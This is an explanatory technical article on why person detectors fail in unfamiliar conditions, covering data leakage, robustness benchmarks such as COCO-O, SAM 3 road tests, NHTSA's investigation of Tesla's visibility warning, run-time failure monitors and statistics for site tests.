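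*Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) quotes an engineer who had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them randomly, 70% for training and 30% for validation. One effect of data leakage that practitioners noticed was unexpectedly high performance in situations for which they had little data. Venkat and Anjali found that in one public release of the mountain search images, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, lists nearly identical frames in training and test data as a lack of independence.

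Venkat and Anjali also show how much the split between training and test images can matter. In a public collection of thermal drone images, all 39 recording blocks supplied frames to both sets. Their own small detector found 32.7% of people on this split, but 12.3% when they kept whole blocks out of training. In both cases, they set the threshold to allow about one false box per ten images. They call the comparison exploratory because they had tuned the detector's first stage on images from some of the held-out blocks. They also had to infer the blocks from the file numbering, so some may not be separate flights. Each block has its own altitude and lighting, so memorized backgrounds can't explain the whole difference.

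Developers should put all the images from each camera in either the training set or the test set. Removing near-duplicates isn't enough. *Standing on Open Shoulders* grouped similar images before splitting them, which eliminated the near-duplicates it checked for, but 16% to 18% of the validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image. Developers should also choose the confidence threshold on cameras outside the test set, because a threshold chosen on the test cameras hides the kind of drift that Venkat and Anjali measured.

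When data are split by camera, a test set of a million frames from five cameras covers only five places, and one busy place can dominate the average. In the mountain search images, one of the 15 locations has 1,312 of the 3,091 people. Recall for each camera is therefore more informative than a single total.

The right way to split images into training and test sets depends on where the detector will run. If it will run only on the cameras that supplied its training images, testing it on those cameras is fair as long as the test frames come from different days, as in the 2018 camera-trap study. If a supplier wants to sell it for use in buildings that supplied no training images, only its score on new cameras is relevant.

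## Whether larger general-purpose models fail less

A supplier can't collect training images from every building where it might sell a detector. It could instead start from a large model trained on a much wider range of pictures, in the hope that some of them resemble the new site. In 2023, Mao and colleagues tested how well more than 100 detectors cope with unusual pictures in general, using COCO-O, a test set they assembled with COCO's 80 object classes.

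### Effective robustness

COCO-O has 6,782 images from the internet, with 26,624 labelled objects, in six groups: bad weather, paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches, and handmade objects such as toys and origami. Mao and colleagues found the images with searches such as "cartoon + dog + car". Faster R-CNN, a classic two-stage detector, scored an mAP of 37.4 on COCO and 16.4 on COCO-O.

Detectors that do better on COCO usually do better on COCO-O too, so a high COCO-O score may just reflect a good detector. To correct for this, Mao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of 11 classic detectors. The line predicts a COCO-O score of 0.45 times the COCO score. A detector's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

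effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

For example, the detector EVA scored 64.2 on COCO. The line predicts a score of 0.45 × 64.2 = 28.9 on COCO-O, but EVA scored 57.8, so its effective robustness is 57.8 − 28.9 = 28.9.

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN with Swin-B backbone | 51.9 | 25.5 | 2.2 |
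| ViTDet-H | 58.7 | 34.3 | 7.9 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | 24.9 |
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | 28.9 |

Cascade Mask R-CNN and GLIP-L score almost the same on COCO, but GLIP-L scores nearly twice as high on COCO-O. Someone choosing between them by COCO scores alone would miss this difference.

A detector with an effective robustness of zero still loses 55% of its score on the shifted images, as the classic detectors did. The measure is useful for comparing training methods, but the score on the shifted images matters more to somebody who wants to install a detector.

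### What made detectors more robust

Mao and colleagues changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time. The backbone, which turns pixels into features, mattered most. Replacing the standard ResNet-50 with a newer backbone, PVTv2-B2, raised the COCO-O score from 16.4 to 24.9 and effective robustness from −0.4 to 4.3. Changing the neck or the head made little difference, though a more advanced neck lowered effective robustness to −2.0.

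DETR, an early transformer-based detector, did worse than the line predicts. Mao and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on its training data to locate objects, whereas older detectors use rules written by people. They leave the cause open. However, later transformer-based detectors with larger backbones and more training data were among the most robust in the survey.

More varied training pictures also helped. Faster R-CNN's effective robustness rose from −0.4 to 1.2 when its ResNet-50 backbone was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the ImageNet photo collection. EVA scored much higher, at 28.9, but it combines a backbone of about a billion parameters (adjustable weights) with far more training data, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed. ViTDet-H scored highest among detectors without additional training data, at 7.9.

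Training for longer on the same photographs did not clearly improve robustness, but mixing pairs of training images together did. When Mao and colleagues removed this mixing step from the detector YOLOX-S, its COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7.

Robust detectors can be slow. On the hardware in the survey, EVA processed 0.8 images per second and GLIP-L 0.5, which is too slow for a car. YOLOv7 processed 161 images per second and scored 29.0 on COCO-O.

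Scores have risen further since then. A detector built on the 7-billion-parameter backbone from *DINOv3* (2025) scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of 36.8. It doesn't show the large drop that classic detectors suffered. Its higher score on COCO-O doesn't mean that sketches are easier than photographs, because the two sets contain different pictures.

### One relevant group out of six

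Of the groups in COCO-O, which include pictures of tattoos, only the weather group resembles the conditions that make installed person detectors fail. COCO-O has no group for camera angle, darkness or clothing, although some of the weather pictures show rainy nights. Mao and colleagues also give no separate scores for people.

Weather was the easiest group. Faster R-CNN scored 25.1 on it and 9.8 on sketches, because rain and snow usually leave most of an object's shape and colour intact. People also tend to post pictures with a recognizable subject, so the group probably contains little fog thick enough to hide a person completely.

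Weather counts for one sixth of the overall COCO-O score. If a new model gains 12 points on each of the other five groups and none on weather, its overall score rises by 10 points, but it is no better in fog.

Large models may also have trained on pictures like those in COCO-O, as Mao and colleagues warn. The internet is full of cartoons and sketches, so they may not be unusual to a model that has learned from billions of web pictures. Its ability to detect people in cartoons would be just as useful, but its COCO-O score would be weak evidence of how well it detects people in conditions that rarely appear online, such as footage from a ceiling camera.

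### Detectors that search for a word

An open-vocabulary detector finds whatever the user names in text. One network turns the word "person" into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each promising region of the image. A region scores higher the closer its list is to the word's list. Because these models learn from pictures with descriptions as well as from labelled boxes, their training can cover far more than COCO's 80 classes. They can be used "zero-shot", or without further training for the task.

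*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Chhipa, De and colleagues, 2024) tested the open-vocabulary models OWL-ViT, YOLO-World and Grounding DINO. Grounding DINO is a different model from DINOv3. The table gives the three models' mAP on COCO-O, with the five groups other than weather averaged.

| Model | COCO | Weather | Other five groups | All six groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 19.5 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
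| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 48.4 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |

Grounding DINO had a much higher overall effective robustness than YOLO-World, 19.7 compared with 5.7, but YOLO-World did 4 points better in bad weather. An operator who chose between them by overall score would have picked the worse detector for foggy streets.

These models would probably score lower in normal use, because Chhipa and colleagues gave each model a list of the classes present in each picture. A camera's operator doesn't know in advance whether anyone is in view.

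Chhipa and colleagues also used COCO-C, which adds 15 kinds of artificial damage to COCO photographs, each at five levels of severity. The table shows mAP at the mildest and most severe levels for some of the kinds most relevant to cameras.

| Damage | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 20.9 → 15.4 | 29.8 → 19.6 | 23.9 → 21.9 |
| Low contrast | 21.1 → 2.3 | 29.7 → 1.6 | 23.7 → 11.0 |
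| Random noise | 22.4 → 4.6 | 28.2 → 2.1 | 21.8 → 12.7 |
| Motion blur | 19.4 → 5.5 | 27.9 → 2.8 | 21.8 → 10.6 |
| Coarse pixels | 24.8 → 8.5 | 23.4 → 0.6 | 23.3 → 9.9 |

YOLO-World had the largest drop, from 39.3 on the original photographs to 0.6 on coarsely pixelated ones. This is a worrying result for a model that did so well in COCO-O's weather, because distant people also consist of only a few pixels. Severe loss of contrast was far more harmful than COCO-C's severe "fog". Real fog affects an image mainly by reducing its contrast, so COCO-C's fog must be fairly mild.

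Grounding DINO held up best at the severe levels. Its drop from the original photographs can't be calculated fairly, because Chhipa and colleagues took its COCO score of 48.4 from the model's own paper. In their tests, it scored 26.1 on slightly brightened photographs. Such a small change is unlikely to cut a detector's score almost in half, so most of the gap probably comes from a different test set-up.

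The third test set, COCO-DC, contains 1,127 COCO photographs with altered backgrounds. The alterations resemble the background swaps in *ContextShift*, but some are designed to mislead a model.

| Background | OWL-ViT | YOLO-World | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5 | 49.8 | 40.4 |
| Based on a caption of the picture | 34.2 | 39.5 | 42.6 |
| Changed colour | 33.4 | 29.3 | 44.4 |
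| Changed texture | 30.6 | 28.4 | 43.9 |
| Designed to mislead | 22.8 | 24.6 | 34.7 |

The misleading backgrounds cut YOLO-World's score in half and OWL-ViT's by almost as much. Grounding DINO's score fell only 14% on them and rose on the other three kinds of background. All three models had broad training, so broad training alone doesn't keep a detector from being affected by the background.

### Bad weather and dark roads

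Tests from 2026 evaluated newer models, including Meta's SAM 3, on real roads. SAM 3 marks every object that fits a short phrase. *SAM 3* (2025) reports that the model scores 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O without training on COCO, for an effective robustness of about 30.

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, compared it with YOLOv8l and Co-DETR, a large transformer-based detector. They drove a car with five cameras through 25 combinations of route, weather and light, and labelled 30 images from each. The table shows each detector's mAP averaged over four routes: a campus, a highway, a residential area and a rural road.

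| Condition | YOLOv8l | Co-DETR | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35 | 60 | 59 |
| Fog | 33 | 58 | 61 |
| Rain | 37 | 60 | 58 |
| Snow | 35 | 56 | 54 |
| Low light | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| No light | 25 | 31 | 45 |

The two large models were far ahead of YOLOv8l in fog, rain and snow. In the dark, Co-DETR lost most of its lead, while SAM 3 stayed well ahead. Co-DETR scores about 9 points higher than SAM 3 on COCO, so choosing between them by an ordinary benchmark would have meant picking the weaker model for unlit roads. All three did worst on the unlit highway, where YOLOv8l scored 13, Co-DETR 26 and SAM 3 27.

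Much of the drop in scores in the dark probably comes from models failing to recognize objects that are visible in the images. Gohari and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that cameras alone have reached a physical limit, but they labelled only objects that a person could identify, so the images must have contained enough evidence to recognize them. Imprecise boxes may also lower the scores, because motion blur makes an object's edges hard to place.

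These scores average eight classes, including cars and traffic lights, so they can hide poor detection of people, who made up only 17.7% of the labelled objects, or about 22 per combination. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained several standard detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Car detection stayed comparatively stable, but the detectors located pedestrians less and less reliably as visibility fell.

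SAM 3 came last in a Finnish test scored only on detecting people. For *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026), Bouzoulas, Jäppinen and colleagues drove around Espoo and Helsinki at night and labelled 1,173 pedestrians in about 1,400 images. They tested each model at the threshold that best balanced its precision and recall.

| Model, without further training | Recall | Precision | AP at an IoU of 0.5 |
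|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11l | 15.4% | 59.6% | 19.9 |
| RF-DETR | 15.3% | 44.6% | 20.4 |
| SAM 3 | 12.5% | 38.1% | 12.7 |

SAM 3 missed seven out of eight pedestrians. Many were far from the car, so they looked small as well as dark. Some may have been invisible in the colour images. The car carried a thermal camera as well, and if annotators used its images to find people, the labels could include pedestrians who hardly show up in the colour images.

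Object size is one likely reason SAM 3 won one test and lost the other. Gohari and colleagues left out objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, which would remove many distant pedestrians. The confidence threshold may also matter. They ignored all boxes scoring below 0.5 for every model. SAM 3's developers designed their own tests around that threshold, so it suits their model, but the other two models may have given correct boxes lower scores. The test in Finland used the best threshold for each model, which removed this advantage.

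Bouzoulas and colleagues also ran SAM 3 on thermal street images from another collection. It found 31.5% of the labelled objects, while a YOLO model trained on thermal images found 75.0%. Thermal training gave the YOLO model an advantage, but both models processed the same images, so most of the objects SAM 3 missed could be detected.

### Large models as teachers

A model that is too slow to run in a car can still label training images for a faster one. Gohari and colleagues used SAM 3 to label the rest of their recordings, then fine-tuned YOLOv8l on the result. YOLOv8l's average mAP rose from 34.2 to 50.2, and its mAP in fog on the highway rose from 17 to 45. Before fine-tuning, YOLOv8l was evidently missing much that it could have learned to detect in those images.

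Some of this gain may not carry over to other roads. The training and test images came from the same drives, at two frames per second, so a test image could have a near-copy in the training set.

A teacher model has to perform well in the condition for which it supplies labels. Bouzoulas and colleagues labelled their thermal images automatically and transferred the boxes to the matching colour images. Training on about 51,000 images labelled by the thermally trained YOLO model raised YOLOv11l's recall at night from 15.4% to 20.8%. Training on labels from SAM 3, which handles thermal images poorly, lowered it to 8.7%.

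### Views from above

There appears to be no published test of SAM 3 or a similarly recent general-purpose model on people under a ceiling camera. The closest evidence comes from aerial images. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 such images with 80 object classes. The best, OWLv2, reached an F1 score of only 27.6%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.)

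Much of the trouble came from the number of class names the models had to choose from. When Tsourveloudis gave them only the classes relevant to each image, about three on average instead of 80, performance improved fifteenfold. A system that searches only for people would avoid most of this confusion, so the result doesn't show that these models can't recognize a person from above. Aerial pictures also differ from a ceiling camera's view in distance and lens.

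### Wider coverage or a better average?

Optimists about large models argue that conditions are unfamiliar only to detectors with narrow training, because a large enough set of training pictures will include fog, snow and odd angles. Results on COCO-O and in real fog support this view, as does a comparison in *SAM 3* between two versions of OWLv2. The version with some training on LVIS, a collection that labels COCO's photographs in more detail, scored 46.1 on COCO and 23.9 on COCO-O. The version without it scored 38.2 and 42.4. The LVIS training apparently made the detector better at ordinary photographs and much worse at COCO-O's unusual pictures. However, the version with LVIS training also scored higher on three of the four image test sets in the SAM 3 developers' own benchmark.

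Sceptics reply that broad training improves average performance but leaves models weak in rare conditions, because web collections contain few examples of them. The results for Finnish pedestrians fit this view, as do SAM 3's on RF100-VL, a benchmark of specialized image collections, where it scored 15.2 without further training and 36.5 when given ten examples. Some of those collections use technical terms that SAM 3 wasn't built to handle, which explains part of the low score. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) found that Grounding DINO reached an mAP of 34.3 on Foggy Cityscapes without further training, but that combining its knowledge with that of a detector trained on clear street scenes consistently gave better results.

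Both sides expect a large model to score well on COCO-O, so a high score can't show which side is right. Recall for people in each condition would be more informative, especially if compared with the number of training images that show that condition. If recall stays high in conditions with almost no training images, the optimists are right that broad training helps in new conditions. If recall rises and falls with the number of images, the model handles only the conditions its training covered.

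Removing a condition from the training data is an even better test. *SAM 3* did this with food and drink, and adding images from that category back improved the model's results on it, so broad training on everything else had left a gap. The gap was much larger in the *Archangel* drone tests when the training images left out people lying down. Neither experiment involved a ceiling camera, but both support the sceptics on conditions missing from the training data, while the road tests support the optimists on ordinary bad weather. Testing this for overhead views would require training one large model with overhead images and another without them, then comparing their recall on the same ceiling footage.

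## Site tests and run-time warnings

No detector works in every condition, so a system should at least warn people when its cameras are failing. Tesla built such a warning into Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to stay attentive. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has been investigating FSD crashes in sun glare, fog and dust.

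### Tesla's visibility warning

Tesla's FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver. This software is a run-time monitor, a separate check that works while the system is in use.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, 2024, covering four crashes and an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In one of the crashes, a pedestrian was struck and killed by a Tesla, a 2021 Model Y according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

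On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage. By then it had identified nine crashes and still only one death. The new document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say whether the software detected the pedestrian who died.

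Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have prevented the crash only if the driver had reacted to it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated one.

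We can't tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails, because when it warns a driver in time, there is usually no crash to report. NHTSA also believes that crashes may have gone unreported, because Tesla said that limitations in its data kept it from identifying them consistently.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2, 2026) asks Tesla for the missing figures on how often the monitor was right and wrong, both when it raised an alarm and when it didn't, and on how many of its training examples showed fog, glare or dust. The letter also asks about "direct photon-counting", which Tesla says eliminates the degradation that glare causes (NHTSA quotes an April 2025 earnings call). Using the sensor's raw counts might preserve detail lost in converting them to an ordinary picture, but it can't recover an outline from pixels that glare has filled to their limit.

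Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents. The timeline in Digital Trends' October 2026 article *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* shows no recall resulting from this investigation.

### Unusual images and missed people

A monitor can check whether an image is unusual (novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection) and estimate whether the detector is missing somebody in it (failure prediction). Their results differ surprisingly often.

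Suppose a camera records 1,000 images, 100 of them unusual. The person detector misses someone in 20 of the unusual images and 80 of the ordinary ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag exactly the 100 unusual images, so it would catch only 20 of the 100 failures, and 80 of its 100 warnings would be needless.

Real detectors behave somewhat like this. Zimmermann and colleagues found that YOLOv8l detected 66.1% of the people in COCO-O's weather images, compared with 64.3% in ordinary COCO photographs. A monitor that rejected every picture of rain, snow or fog would have discarded images that the detector handled as well as usual. The people in the weather images may be larger or less crowded, which would offset the effect of the weather. The detector also missed more than a third of the people in ordinary photographs, which need not contain anything unusual for a monitor to flag.

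*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a run-time monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. In the paper's experiments, comparing monitors by how well they recognized novel images did not show which one caught errors best. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds that most novelty detectors were designed for models that classify whole images, and very few exist for object detection.

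One common novelty detector, KNN (for "*k* nearest neighbours"), stores a summary of the person detector's features for each training image. It then measures the distance from a new image's summary to the fifth-closest stored one. A large distance means that the training set contained few similar images. The method needs no examples of failures, but it cannot learn which differences affect detection. A field of snow may be far from every training image even though the person in front of it is easy to detect.

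Zimmermann and colleagues compared three novelty detectors, KNN and two similar methods, with their own failure predictor. The score is the chance that a monitor rates a random image in which the person detector missed somebody as riskier than a random image in which it missed nobody, so guessing gives 50%. On COCO, the novelty detectors scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, and the failure predictor scored 92.9%. On COCO-O, KNN improved to 68.9% and the failure predictor fell to 80.3%. Novelty is evidently a better sign of missed people when some of the images are very strange.

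### Comparing the features of two models

Zimmermann and colleagues' Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP) method compares features from YOLOv8l with features from DINO, a general vision model trained on images without labels.

YOLOv8l processes the image as usual, and KGFP takes the detector's three feature maps. These maps exist even when the detector returns no boxes, so they may contain traces of a person whose score was too low. DINO processes the same image and summarizes it in 768 numbers.

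A small network then merges the three feature maps, using DINO's summary to help decide which parts matter, and compresses the result into 64 numbers. Another network compresses DINO's summary into 64 numbers as well. KGFP measures the angle between these two lists, *a* and *b*, using their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With two numbers per list, the similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24 / 25 = 0.96, while that of (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. KGFP accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 32°, and otherwise raises a warning.

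The angle is meaningful only after the two small networks are trained. Zimmermann and colleagues ran YOLOv8l on COCO's training photographs and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector missed even one person. Training pushed the two lists together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. It did not change YOLOv8l or DINO.

Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. Zimmermann and colleagues see this as a safety feature, because the monitor should warn by default if an image is so strange that either model produces nonsense. But a network's output on a strange image isn't random, so the two lists can still be similar.

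It is also unclear how much the angle matters. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary small network that classified the combined features, recall on accepted COCO images fell only from 84.5% to 83.7%. A monitor that used DINO alone reached 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two models' features and training on examples of failures. KGFP can be loosely described as measuring disagreement between two models, but the two lists aren't independent, because DINO's summary influences both.

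### Results on accepted images

The table shows YOLOv8l's recall for people, first on all images and then on only those each monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs set aside from COCO's training set to choose a KGFP threshold that would reject 5% of safe images. They kept that threshold for COCO-O, as an operator without labelled images from the new site would have to.

| Images | All | Accepted by KGFP | Accepted by KNN |
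|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% | 65.1% |
| COCO-O weather | 66.1% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Paintings | 29.7% | 36.2% | 32.8% |
| Handmade objects | 31.5% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Sketches | 24.9% | 29.5% | 32.7% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Tattoos | 9.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |

On COCO, KGFP cut the miss rate among accepted images by more than half, from 35.7% to 15.5%. On the weather images, it cut the rate by about a sixth. The paper's conclusion gives a recall of 85% on new kinds of images too, but the paper's results contradict this.

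In the cartoons that the KGFP monitor accepted, the detector missed four out of five people, and the operator would have received no warning. Cartoons are irrelevant to a building site, but a ceiling camera's view is also very different from COCO's photographs, and KGFP has not been tested on overhead images. A monitor trained on the same narrow range of pictures as its detector may be unreliable in the unfamiliar conditions where people need it.

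Even the result on ordinary photographs needs some caution, because a monitor could do quite well by rejecting crowded pictures. An image counts as unsafe if the detector misses even one person, and a crowded image has many people to miss. If the detector finds each person with a probability of 64.3%, independently of the others, it finds everyone in a group of four 17% of the time and in a group of ten only 1% of the time. Comparing KGFP with a monitor that only counts boxes would show how much more KGFP has learned.

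### What rejecting images costs

KGFP doesn't find any of the missing people. Recall rises because the monitor removes difficult images from the calculation.

Suppose 100 people appear in front of a camera and the detector finds 64 of them. The monitor rejects images containing 40 people, of whom the detector had found 13. The detector found 51 of the 60 people in the accepted images, so recall on those images is 85%. If the system ignores the rejected images, it now finds 51 people instead of 64. Rejecting images makes the system safer only if something else protects the 40 people in them.

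Zimmermann and colleagues don't report how many images KGFP rejected, but their other figures imply that at least 24% of the labelled people were in rejected images. The COCO test photographs contain 10,777 labelled people, and YOLOv8l found about 6,930 of them. Its recall on accepted images was 84.5%, so even if everyone it found was in an accepted image, those images contained at most 6,930 / 0.845 ≈ 8,200 people. The true share in rejected images is almost certainly higher, because YOLOv8l will have found some people in those images too.

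The 5% figure is the share of safe images that the monitor rejects by mistake. The share of all images it rejects can be much higher, because it also correctly rejects many unsafe ones. Suppose half of 1,000 images are unsafe and the monitor catches 70% of them. It then rejects 350 unsafe images and 25 safe ones, or 37.5% of the total.

KGFP also needs extra computing power, since DINO has to process the image as well. Zimmermann and colleagues didn't measure the delay this adds. They suggest checking only every few frames of a video to save time, although a person could then cross in front of a fast vehicle between two checks.

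### Walking past every camera

Before anybody depends on a detector, a site test measures how many people it misses. Testers walk past each installed camera, and a log records when and where they walked. The log includes people completely hidden by darkness or fog, who would be missing from labels drawn on the recorded images.

Before the test, the operator needs to define a miss. For a camera that counts visitors, detecting each person once as they pass may be enough. For a camera that stops a forklift truck, the detector has to find the person while the truck can still stop in time. At 10 km/h, with half a second for the system to react and braking at 2 m/s², the truck needs about 3.3 m to stop. A detection when the person is 2 m away therefore counts as a miss. The testers should keep the truck parked and mark these distances on the floor.

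A site test must also use the confidence threshold that the system will use in operation. If the operator later raises the threshold because of false alarms, the test result no longer applies.

The passages should match the conditions in which people will appear, so they should cover every camera at the hours when the lighting differs most, with testers in the clothes people wear on the site. For a ceiling camera, some passages should go directly beneath it and others near the edge of its view. In a warehouse, testers should crouch, carry boxes or push trolleys. Testers tend to walk upright through the middle of the picture unless somebody gives them a route.

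If the detector misses someone, the operator should save the images, brighten them and check whether a human viewer can find the person. If the viewer can't, adding a lamp, moving the camera or trying a different sensor is a better first step than further training.

A site test may miss some conditions, such as fog that doesn't occur that week or a lamp that fails later. The operator should repeat the test whenever a camera moves or the lighting or clothing changes. After a software update, the operator can quickly check the new detector by running it on the old recordings, provided nobody has used those recordings to train it or choose its threshold.

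### The rule of three

A test without a single miss doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. Suppose the detector misses a person in a fraction *p* of passages. The chance that it misses nobody in *n* independent passages is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

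*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, if a detector misses no one in 300 passages, the upper limit on its miss rate is 3 / 300 = 1%, with 95% confidence. A detector that misses 1% of people would pass this test only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time.

| Passages without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector misses one person in 300 passages, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two misses it rises to about 2.1%. The operator can't discard a failed test and try again, because a detector with a miss rate of 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. A new test is legitimate if the operator has changed the detector or the lighting.

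Frames from the same passage aren't independent. A person who takes ten seconds to cross the picture appears in 300 frames at 30 frames per second, but in the same clothes, under the same light and against the same background, so a detector that finds them in one frame will probably find them in the next. The 300 frames therefore count as one passage, and one passage without a miss shows only, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 95%.

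Passages by the same tester can also give similar results. If ten testers each walk past 30 times, the detector may have trouble with one tester's coat every time. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of passages by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of passages per tester and *ρ* measures how similar each tester's results are, from 0 to 1. If *ρ* is 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 passages are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the limit is 3.9% instead of 1%. *ρ* can't be estimated from a test without misses, so it is safer to use many testers with a few passages each.

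The upper limit on the miss rate applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Four cameras, three times of day and three outfits make 36 combinations, so 300 passages allow only about eight for each. Eight passages without a miss put the upper limit for a single combination at 31%. A detector that misses one in five people in a rain cape at the back door at night still has a 17% chance of detecting all eight. A sensible plan is to try every combination a few times, then run 300 new passages in the one that looks most dangerous.

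### After the warning

A site test can find conditions in which a detector fails, and a monitor can warn when conditions change after the test. With a fixed camera, a simple monitor may work better than a neural network. The operator can paint a black and white marker on a post at the far end of the area and measure its contrast in the image. If fog, smoke or a dirty lens reduces the contrast too far, the camera has also lost information about people at that distance. This measurement doesn't test whether the detector will recognize a person in unusual clothing in clear air.

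The warning has to trigger a useful response. Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator or switching to a "minimal risk maneuver", such as bringing a vehicle safely to a halt. A visitor counter might only need to mark its figures as unreliable. A backup sensor helps if it still works in the conditions that caused the camera to fail, so a second ordinary camera is a poor backup in fog.

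Telling the driver is the weakest response if the car is moving fast. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the alert and brake travels 83 m in that time. Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 48 m. If the warning comes when a person is 100 m away, it comes too late. Digital Trends describes how drivers become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving smoothly, so three seconds may be optimistic. The car should therefore start slowing down by itself as soon as visibility deteriorates. (In ADAC's fog tests, the Subaru told the driver about the poor visibility and switched itself off, which leaves the driver to do the slowing.)

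False alarms limit how often a system can respond this strongly. Suppose a camera checks one image per second during an eight-hour shift, or 28,800 images, and the detector misses somebody in one image out of a thousand. A monitor that catches 80% of these failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe images would give 23 justified warnings and about 1,440 false ones. About one warning in 63 would be real, so most people would soon stop paying attention.

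Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but also means missing more failures. The system could wait until a warning has lasted three seconds, which would remove brief false alarms but delay every real warning by three seconds. The wait would not remove false alarms with a permanent cause, such as a coat on a hook.

Making the alert less intrusive carries a similar risk. In 2024, Tesla changed FSD's alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and for any studies of how it affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and react. It has also asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce needless braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards.

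A milder automatic response can make false alarms easier to tolerate. If a forklift truck slows from 10 to 5 km/h after a warning, its braking distance falls to a quarter and the driver loses only a few seconds. The truck can then stop fully only if the warning persists or a second sensor detects something in its path.
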